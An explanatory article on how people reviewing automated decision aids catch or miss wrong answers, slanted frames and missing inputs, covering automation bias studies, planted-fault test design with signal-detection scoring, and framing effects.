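# How people notice framing and missing information when a machine recommends a decision

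## What checking a machine's recommendation involves

A decision aid is any automated system that gives a person a recommendation, a prediction, an alert or a draft. Examples include flight planners, hospital risk scores and chatbots. The person usually makes the final decision and is responsible for checking the aid's output before acting on it. Researchers have studied this checking for more than four decades, and much of their work is about whether people notice when the aid's answer is wrong. But a correct answer can still be a poor guide to the decision if the aid addressed a different question from the one that matters or lacked a fact that would have changed the answer.

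### A correct prediction and a poor decision

Many health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use software to rank patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one such product, details that vendors usually keep private. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, giving the doctors some background on each patient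 and asking them to consider enrolment.

The score predicted cost well. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, and the two groups' costs were also close at every other level. But the programme was meant to help sick people, and Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and worse dealings with the health system. A low predicted cost could therefore mean that a patient was healthy or that a sick patient was getting little treatment. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups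 were equally ill at the cut-off. In this simulation, the Black share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The doctors were supposed to check the score, but they seem to have changed little. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random within each score level would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.83), whereas picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but these figures do not clearly show that they corrected any. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the figures do not reflect the doctors' judgement alone. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the doctors may not have known what the score represented.

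### Four faults

A recommendation can fail in at least four ways, and a check that exposes one of them may do nothing for the others.

A **wrong answer** is an error in the quantity the aid estimates. The software would have given a wrong answer if it had predicted low costs for a patient whose bills then reached six figures. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by comparing the answer with other evidence about the same quantity.

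A **slanted or too narrow frame** is a fault in the question. The frame consists of the question's wording, the options offered, the goal assumed and the point of comparison. At the hospital, the assumed goal was to predict spending, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed that. The vendor had reasons for choosing this goal. The programme existed partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

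The British system for matching donated livers to patients is a harder case. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, ranks patients by a score equal to their estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The score ignores years of life after the fifth, which would seem to work against a patient of thirty who might live another forty years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients appear unable to get a transplant however ill they are. But after the score was introduced, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across ages, so five years is not clearly the wrong horizon. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the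 frame is faulty, because they want different things from the decision.

The liver scheme also shows that a human check can come late. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the offer goes to the person with the highest score, whose doctors then judge whether the liver is suitable. If a patient never reaches the top of a list, their doctors have no offer to assess.

A **missing input** is a fact that is relevant to the outcome but was not used by the aid. The hospital's risk scores drew on the previous year's claims, so a diagnosis from last week would not have affected them. A doctor who knows about that diagnosis has *private information*, which is information the aid lacks.

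A recommendation creates a **false sense of urgency** when an alarm or countdown makes people think they must act sooner than the situation requires, or makes a minor matter seem important because its deadline is near. Neither the risk score nor the liver score is known to have this fault, but the risk software would have it if it showed doctors a notice that enrolment closed at five o'clock when places stayed open all month. A doctor who believed the notice would have less time to look for the other faults.

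### What the aid receives and what it does not

A little notation makes missing inputs easier to reason about. Write Y for the outcome that the decision turns on, such as whether a patient dies. Y depends on X, the facts that the aid receives, and on Z, the facts that it does not. At its best, a predictive aid reports the average outcome among past cases that share the same X:

The expected value of Y when X = x is the average of its expected values at each possible value z of Z, weighted by the probability that Z = z when X = x: E[Y | X = x] = Σ P(Z = z | X = x) × E[Y | X = x, Z = z], summed over z.

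Here E stands for an average and P for a share of cases. The aid's answer averages over cases with different values of Z, weighted by how often each value occurred. A person who knows the value of Z in the case at hand needs the term for that value, E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. The difference between that term and the aid's answer is the error caused by the missing input.

A research project from the mid-1990s shows how large that error can be. It trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one system, designed to give readable rules, produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals had usually sent them straight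 to intensive care and that care was very effective. Asthma was part of X, but the intensive care that explained the lower death rate was part of Z.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 30% die without it, and that 95% of past asthmatic patients received it. Their average death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%, well below the 10.9% rate among all patients in the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed. An aid that reported 6.25% would be right about past patients, but a doctor who relied on it might send the next asthmatic patient home, where the risk of death would be 30%.

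The asthma rule could also count as a frame fault, because the models estimated which patients would die under usual care and the hospital needed to know which would die if treated at home. The categories sometimes overlap, and for a reviewer the name of the fault matters less than the check that would expose it, which here is to ask what treatment the past patients received. The cost score is a clearer frame fault. It estimated cost instead of Y, so giving it every fact in Z would only have improved its estimate of cost.

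### Automation bias and its two errors

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for following an automated aid instead of checking the other information available. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two errors that can result. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, either without verifying it or despite signs against it. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning recommends it. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the aid raised no alert. For example, a gauge moves into the red, but no warning sounds and the pilot does nothing.

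Omission errors are easily confused with missing inputs. An omission error is a person's failure to act when the aid gives no prompt. A missing input is a gap in the information the aid used, and it can occur even when the aid makes a recommendation. The same gap can lead to either an omission error or a commission error. Suppose an aid lacks the facts about intensive care and recommends sending an asthmatic patient home. A doctor who complies makes a commission error. If the aid only flags high-risk patients and doesn't flag this one, a doctor who therefore takes no action makes an omission error.

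In Skitka's simulated flights, the gauges beside the aid were always accurate and the participants knew it, so anyone who looked could see that the aid was wrong. A missing input often cannot be checked this way. A doctor who reads that a patient is at the 60th percentile of risk sees nothing on the screen to contradict it, and has to think of the missing fact unprompted. For the same reason, "automation bias" does not describe every failure to correct an aid. The term implies that the person had other information to check, which is not true of a doctor who had no way to learn that a risk score represented cost.

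### Where the subject comes from

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where designers were replacing manual control with computers. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but still leaves them every task the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include the hardest one, taking over when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but operators may have become less skilled through lack of practice.

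The operator's other remaining job is monitoring, which Bainbridge thought close to hopeless. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her deeper objection was that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Companies install a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

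Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to catching wrong answers, which requires redoing the calculation. A doctor can ask whether a risk score measures cost or illness, or whether it includes last week's diagnosis, without recomputing it. Bainbridge thought a human check at this level was still conceivable, though asking such questions takes time and knowledge of both the aid and the case. She argued that an operator who must act quickly can do so only on minimal information, and that a proliferation of flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help". She also held that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but become less effective under it. Her paper is based on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment.

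The experiments came out of aviation in the 1990s. Manufacturers and regulators had automated more of the cockpit to reduce human error, but Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the aids were creating a new kind of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called the phenomenon "recently documented" and tested it on pilots in simulated flights. In their account, people use the aid's cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information. The term is now used well beyond aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, applies it to over-reliance on AI systems in general and connects it with harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

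Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how the wording of a problem changes people's choices, and how readily people judge from a description without asking what it leaves out. Most of those experiments involved no machine. Applying their findings to decision aids requires an inference, because a person may treat a computer's recommendation differently from a paragraph on a questionnaire.

### Why more accurate aids do not settle the matter

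Better aids give fewer wrong answers, and an aid that takes in more facts leaves fewer of them in Z. But developers usually measure accuracy by comparing an aid's predictions with a recorded outcome, and the choice of that outcome is part of the frame. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this by training three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. All three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

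The models differed most in how well they predicted cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, against 12.1% for the 3% ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model. A buyer who compared products by how well they predict cost, as the Society of Actuaries did, would therefore have preferred the model that served the programme's purpose worse. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would also have passed the cost score, because cost is a reliable and well-measured stand-in for the use of care.

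The pneumonia project faced the same difficulty with a missing input. On one of its data sets, the best neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived.) But the researchers judged the network too risky for real patients. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had found the asthma pattern, the network had surely found it too, along with others that nobody could see by inspecting it. It might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received aggressive treatment. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the network, but they couldn't tell how many similar problems remained. They therefore used logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in which they could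 see the error and correct it by changing a single weight.

Accuracy can make the remaining faults harder to catch. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. If an aid has answered the same question correctly for years, its users have little reason to ask whether it is the right question.

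## Measuring how often people catch a faulty recommendation

Everyday records do not show whether reviewers catch the faults in an aid's recommendations. A hospital can count how often its doctors override a risk score, but some overrides are mistakes, and a doctor who accepts a score may have checked it carefully or not at all. A *planted-fault test* measures this by putting known faults into some recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who ran such a test on schoolteachers, remarks in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Psychologists have run such tests since the 1990s, but nearly all planted only wrong answers, so there is much less evidence on how often people catch a slanted frame or a missing input.

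### Building the test

Suppose a hospital wants to test the doctors who review its risk scores. It collects past cases with known outcomes, shows each doctor a patient's record with a recommendation, and asks the doctor to accept it, override it or request more information.

The test must include some cases without a recommendation. When a doctor misses a faulty recommendation, it may have misled her, or the case may have been too hard for her anyway. Only her performance on similar cases without a recommendation can distinguish these two explanations. The testers should choose at random which cases come with a recommendation, so that the hard cases don't end up mostly in one group.

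A test should include sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. Most should be sound, because people who meet a fault in every third case soon come to expect one. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that highly accurate automation increases over-reliance, so a test full of faults may overstate how often reviewers would catch them in ordinary work. But at a more realistic rate of, say, one fault in a hundred, a reviewer has to work through 2,000 cases to meet 20 faults. One way to get through that many is to slip planted cases into ordinary work over several months, with someone standing by to stop a missed fault before it reaches a patient.

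Testers also have to check that the cases they treat as faultless contain no faults. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes of medical consultations that researchers commonly use as an answer key. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation. If testers present such notes as faultless, they will count some correctly spotted faults as false alarms.

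Each kind of fault needs its own method of planting and its own score:

- **Wrong answer:** change the aid's estimate so that other evidence in the record contradicts it.
- **Slanted frame:** leave the estimate correct but change the question, for example by ranking patients by cost for a programme meant for the sickest, or by leaving out a reasonable treatment option.
- **Missing input:** give the reviewer a fact that the aid lacked and that would change the recommendation, such as last week's diagnosis. In a harder version, the fact is available only to a reviewer who asks for it.

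A catch should count only if the reviewer identified the fault. A doctor who overrides a faulty recommendation for an unrelated reason has rejected it by luck, and this will happen less often in practice.

It is hard to create test cases with a deliberate omission. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of one fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. They also found that two language models agreed little better than chance on how serious each omission was until both had a written grading scheme. Writing such a scheme beforehand would help testers who want to give more weight to dangerous faults.

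### Scoring catches and false alarms

Consider an invented test with 200 cases, in which 20 recommendations are faulty and 180 are sound. Two reviewers go through all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations overridden (hit rate) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound recommendations overridden (false-alarm rate) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Right decisions in total | 170 of 200 (85%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
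| d′ | 1.03 | 0.51 |

B catches more faults, but she overrides so much that her catches say little about her ability to tell a faulty recommendation from a sound one. The measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, isolates that ability. It assumes that every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impressions from sound and faulty recommendations form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer overrides whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

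d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For A this gives −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03, and for B it gives 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.51 (from unrounded values). A reviewer who overrides at random has a d′ of zero.

B catches more faulty recommendations because her threshold for overriding is lower. If A lowered his threshold until he also overrode 40% of the sound recommendations, the model predicts he would catch 78% of the faulty ones, or nearly 16 of the 20.

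A hospital might still prefer B as she is. Compared with A, she catches four more faults and overrides 54 more sound recommendations. If each of those overrides leads to a worse decision, B is the better choice only if a missed fault does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a needless override. If an override only prompts a second opinion, it may take up ten minutes. The share of right decisions is a poor guide, since someone who accepted all 200 recommendations without reading them would score 90% and beat both reviewers.

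Small tests also leave a lot of room for chance. A's 8 catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 22% to 61% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method). B's interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the two overlap widely. The difference of 0.52 between their d′ values has a standard error of about 0.43, so showing that A discriminates better would also take a longer test. Estimating a 40% catch rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 92 faults, or 920 cases if one in ten has a fault. Splitting the faults by kind widens the intervals further. Twenty faults would give six or seven of each kind, and a reviewer who caught three of seven could have a true rate anywhere from 16% to 75%.

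Testing more reviewers makes the measured catch rate more precise, but only for the faults they review. If 100 people review the same four faults, the results will give very little information about how often people would catch a fifth.

### Tests with an unaided comparison

The best-known experiment appears in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students use a simple flight simulator and gave half of them an aid that announced events and recommended responses. According to Skitka's report to NASA, over eight short flights the students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. The aid gave no prompt for six of these events and a wrong prompt for six others.

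Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges and map contradicted it. Skitka counted any response to an unflagged event, even a wrong one, as noticing it.

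Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. If each of those 12 mattered twice as much as an ordinary event, as a rare engine fire well might, the unaided students would have done better overall.

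In a similar comparison using alerts for doctors, Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. For another three, there were no alerts. For the remaining three, the software missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to check the alerts against it.

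Correct alerts cut the total number of prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect alerts raised it by 86.6%. These totals include the students' own slips, such as copying a dose wrongly, so the rates for the planted errors are easier to interpret. Students prescribed the unsafe medicine in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with incorrect ones. Without the no-alert cases, researchers would have attributed the whole 78% to the software, although students evidently miss about half of these errors by themselves. False warnings had a larger effect. Students withheld a safe medicine in 64% of cases with a false warning, compared with 7% without alerts.

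*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a third comparison, in which ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

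In all three experiments, people were less likely to notice something when an aid missed it than when they had no aid. The drop ranged from 29 to 38 percentage points, but the tasks differ so much that this similarity may be a coincidence. The experimenters chose how often each aid failed, so the results are evidence about people, not about the reliability of any current system.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

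Students might be unusually easy to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI system would suggest a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, which is a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

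Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience evidently helped, though RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports only five people in the very experienced group.

The fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is easy to misread. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so the fall combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 40 points. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use.

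*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a 2025 experiment in which nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the scans that the AI marked wrongly as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers showed no such drop, rating them clear in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, the contrast with the mammography result could reflect the individuals who took part as much as the kind of image.

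### Reviewing drafts and suggestions attributed to AI

Since 2025, researchers have turned to text written by language models, where the reviewer reads a fluent draft instead of responding to an alert. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Four of the replies contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these errors as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two failures to recognise an emergency. One patient had signs of a blood clot, and the other, a child, had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, which the draft dismissed as a stomach bug.

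In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. The physicians answered no messages without a draft, so the experiment cannot show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis on their own.

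The two overlooked emergencies resemble missing inputs more than most planted faults do, because the drafts did not account for important symptoms. But the physicians could find those symptoms in the patient's message.

In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six diagnostic cases with a language model available. Those who received deliberately corrupted advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

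In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the label "AI" affects how often people accept a faulty recommendation. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the right grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the 5, and others that an algorithm had.

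When the work deserved an 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labeled as an algorithm's. Goulas and colleagues report that the error was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and county. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference, but the average error was larger under both labels, at 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm. The harsh AI grade had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

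The experiment tests the effect of one word. Every suggested grade was wrong, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate, which is how often teachers reject a correct suggestion. It also could not measure how much the number 5 itself influenced the grades, because no teacher graded without a suggestion. But the results suggest that people treat a strict machine differently from a strict colleague.

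### Which faults people catch

How often people catch a fault seems to depend more on the kind of fault than on the label. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had supplied themselves. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was miswritten, for instance with two digits confused, or invented, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors in which the figure broke a rule for valid answers, such as the requirement that it cover the whole company or be an absolute amount.

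A figure that breaks such a rule may be accurate but measure something other than what was asked for, which makes this error the closest to a frame fault in any of these experiments. The low catch rate is more worrying because the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. A doctor who reviews a risk score has no such written reminder that the score should measure illness. But only seven tables ever carried a wrong figure, so each catch rate comes from one or a few tables and the comparison is weak. The rule-breaking tables may simply have been confusing. In another table, workers had to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise that the suggested figure was correct, and only 21% judged it correctly.

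Organisations sometimes use a second language model to do the checking. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for such a checker by asking whether it scored a flawed clinical note below an otherwise identical intact one. The checkers did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues note that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But Biro's experiment had only four planted errors, so it could have revealed only a very large difference.

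The designs of the main experiments differ in ways that affect how far anyone can compare their catch rates:

| Experiment | Share of recommendations that were faulty | Unaided comparison | Faults planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12 of 100 events | Yes | Missing and wrong prompts |
| Lyell and colleagues | 3 of 6 aided cases | Yes | Missing and wrong alerts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | No | Wrong category |
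| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | No | Factual errors, overlooked emergencies |
| Goulas and colleagues | Every grade | No | Wrong grade |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored tables | No | Wrong figures, some of which broke a rule |

None of these experiments measured whether reviewers objected to a badly chosen question when they were given a correct answer to it. Psychologists have studied related failures in people working without a decision aid, for example by deleting branches from fault trees (diagrams of the possible causes of a breakdown).

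### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation is that people with an aid stop looking at anything else. This fits the flight simulator results, in which aided students overlooked gauges that unaided students read almost perfectly. But if the aided students had been redirecting their attention, they should have done better at the joystick task, and Skitka found no significant improvement. The aided students also reported putting in as much effort as the unaided group.

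Inattention does not fully explain why people follow a wrong recommendation, because some follow it after seeing the evidence against it. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people viewed all the information they needed and still made commission errors, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a similar distinction between *weak* automation bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence that is readily available, and *strong* automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. A display that makes the evidence more prominent can therefore help only people who have not looked at it.

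A second explanation is that checking a suggestion takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers let more errors through, as this explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). In terms of the worked example, the extra typing seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion without making them worse at telling correct suggestions from faulty ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference either, although it was only £0.75.

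Real reviewing can take more work than this. Dartmouth researchers compared AI-drafted replies to patients with replies that clinicians had written. They found that editing a draft can take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. A busy physician may therefore have to skip the editing if the draft is to save time.

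Sharing a task may also weaken people's sense of responsibility for it. Skitka's students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their performance to themselves. Aviation Today adds that people may treat a computer as an authority. It describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They then said in a questionnaire that such a warning alone would not justify a shutdown, so ignorance of the rule did not cause the mistake.

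The third explanation is that following the aid is often sensible. Take a yes-or-no question on which the aid is right 94% of the time and the reviewer alone is right 80% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. They will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- The aid is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.94 × 0.20 = 18.8% of cases.
- The reviewer is right and the aid wrong in 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8% of cases.

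When the reviewer and the aid disagree, the aid is right about 80% of the time (18.8 out of 23.6). If she cannot tell when the aid is wrong, she will make the fewest errors by always deferring to it, but her catch rate on a planted-fault test would then be zero.

A low catch rate therefore shows automation bias only where the reviewer had better evidence available, as the students in the flight simulator did with their gauges. Those students did not especially trust the aid, and on average they estimated the accuracy of its recommendations at 82% when it was 94%. Justified trust explains the mammography result better than automation bias does, because mammograms are often ambiguous and the radiologists had just seen the system give ten correct suggestions in a row.

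It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Goulas and colleagues did find that the AI label had an effect on harsh grades, which they attribute mainly to the teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. But teachers in both versions rated human graders as more able than algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a grade.

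### Rejecting good advice

The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Beck and colleagues trace the idea to 2015 work by Dietvorst and others, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms humans. The experiment by Beck and colleagues did not reproduce the effect. Half of the workers began with three wrong suggestions in a row and half with three correct ones, and the two groups then behaved almost identically. This is a weaker test than one that points out the mistakes, because workers who overlooked them had nothing to react to.

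Beck and colleagues also surveyed some of the workers about AI a week before the task. Those with a low opinion of it rejected more correct suggestions but caught more errors, and were more accurate overall. This doesn't mean organisations should recruit sceptics, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and being suspicious does little harm to accuracy in such a test. In the worked example, where one recommendation in ten is faulty, reviewer A makes the right decision 85% of the time and reviewer B, who overrides more often, 60%. If four in seven were faulty, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give A 61% and B 60%.

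People also fail to use good advice in medicine. Some of the students in the prescribing experiment overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine, often explaining that the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the drug regularly. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either possibility. Much stronger models are now available, so people lose more by ignoring their advice.

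People do accept some good advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) studied ten trainee radiologists. Of the mammograms that a panel of experts judged suspicious, the trainees classed 72.0% as suspicious on their own and 82.3% with access to an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings. They always read each mammogram alone first and then with the AI, so part of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

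## Checking how the question has been framed

To detect a slanted or narrow frame, the reviewer has to examine the question itself, because comparing the aid's answer with other evidence will not expose the problem. She can do this in five steps. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a worn knee to have an operation because 80% of patients recover.

1. Restate the decision without the aid's words. The man writes that he wants to walk to work without pain and has to decide what, if anything, to do about his knee this year.
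2. Name the goal the aid is pursuing and whose goal it is. "Recover" may refer to how far the knee bends after three months, because that is what the clinic records.
3. List the options the aid did not offer, including waiting and doing nothing. He could try physiotherapy, or see how the knee feels in the spring.
4. Reverse gains and losses. If 80 patients in 100 recover, 20 do not.
5. Put the reworded question to the aid again and compare the answers.

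Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but not all five steps together. The evidence on how gains and losses affect people comes mostly from questionnaires without a decision aid. Some newer experiments question language models with no person involved, and others observe people working with an aid's advice.

### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of them, 72% chose A.

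A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Program C is the same as Program A, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, but only 22% of this group chose C.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the point from which people measure an outcome. "Saved" invites them to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, whereas "die" invites them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. In both directions, each further life adds a little less to the total than the one before. Suppose that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 for certain is then worth √200 = 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so the sure option is better.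 But 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of √400 = 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths like a loss of ⅔ × √600 = 16.3, so now the gamble is better. (The square root is only an illustration. Their full theory, called prospect theory, also adjusts the probabilities.)

Each student saw only one version, so none had the chance to notice that the wording mattered. Someone reading a recommendation usually sees only one version too. Tversky and Kahneman held that people are normally unaware of other possible frames, would like their preferences not to depend on the frame, and often don't know what to do when they discover that their preferences do depend on it.

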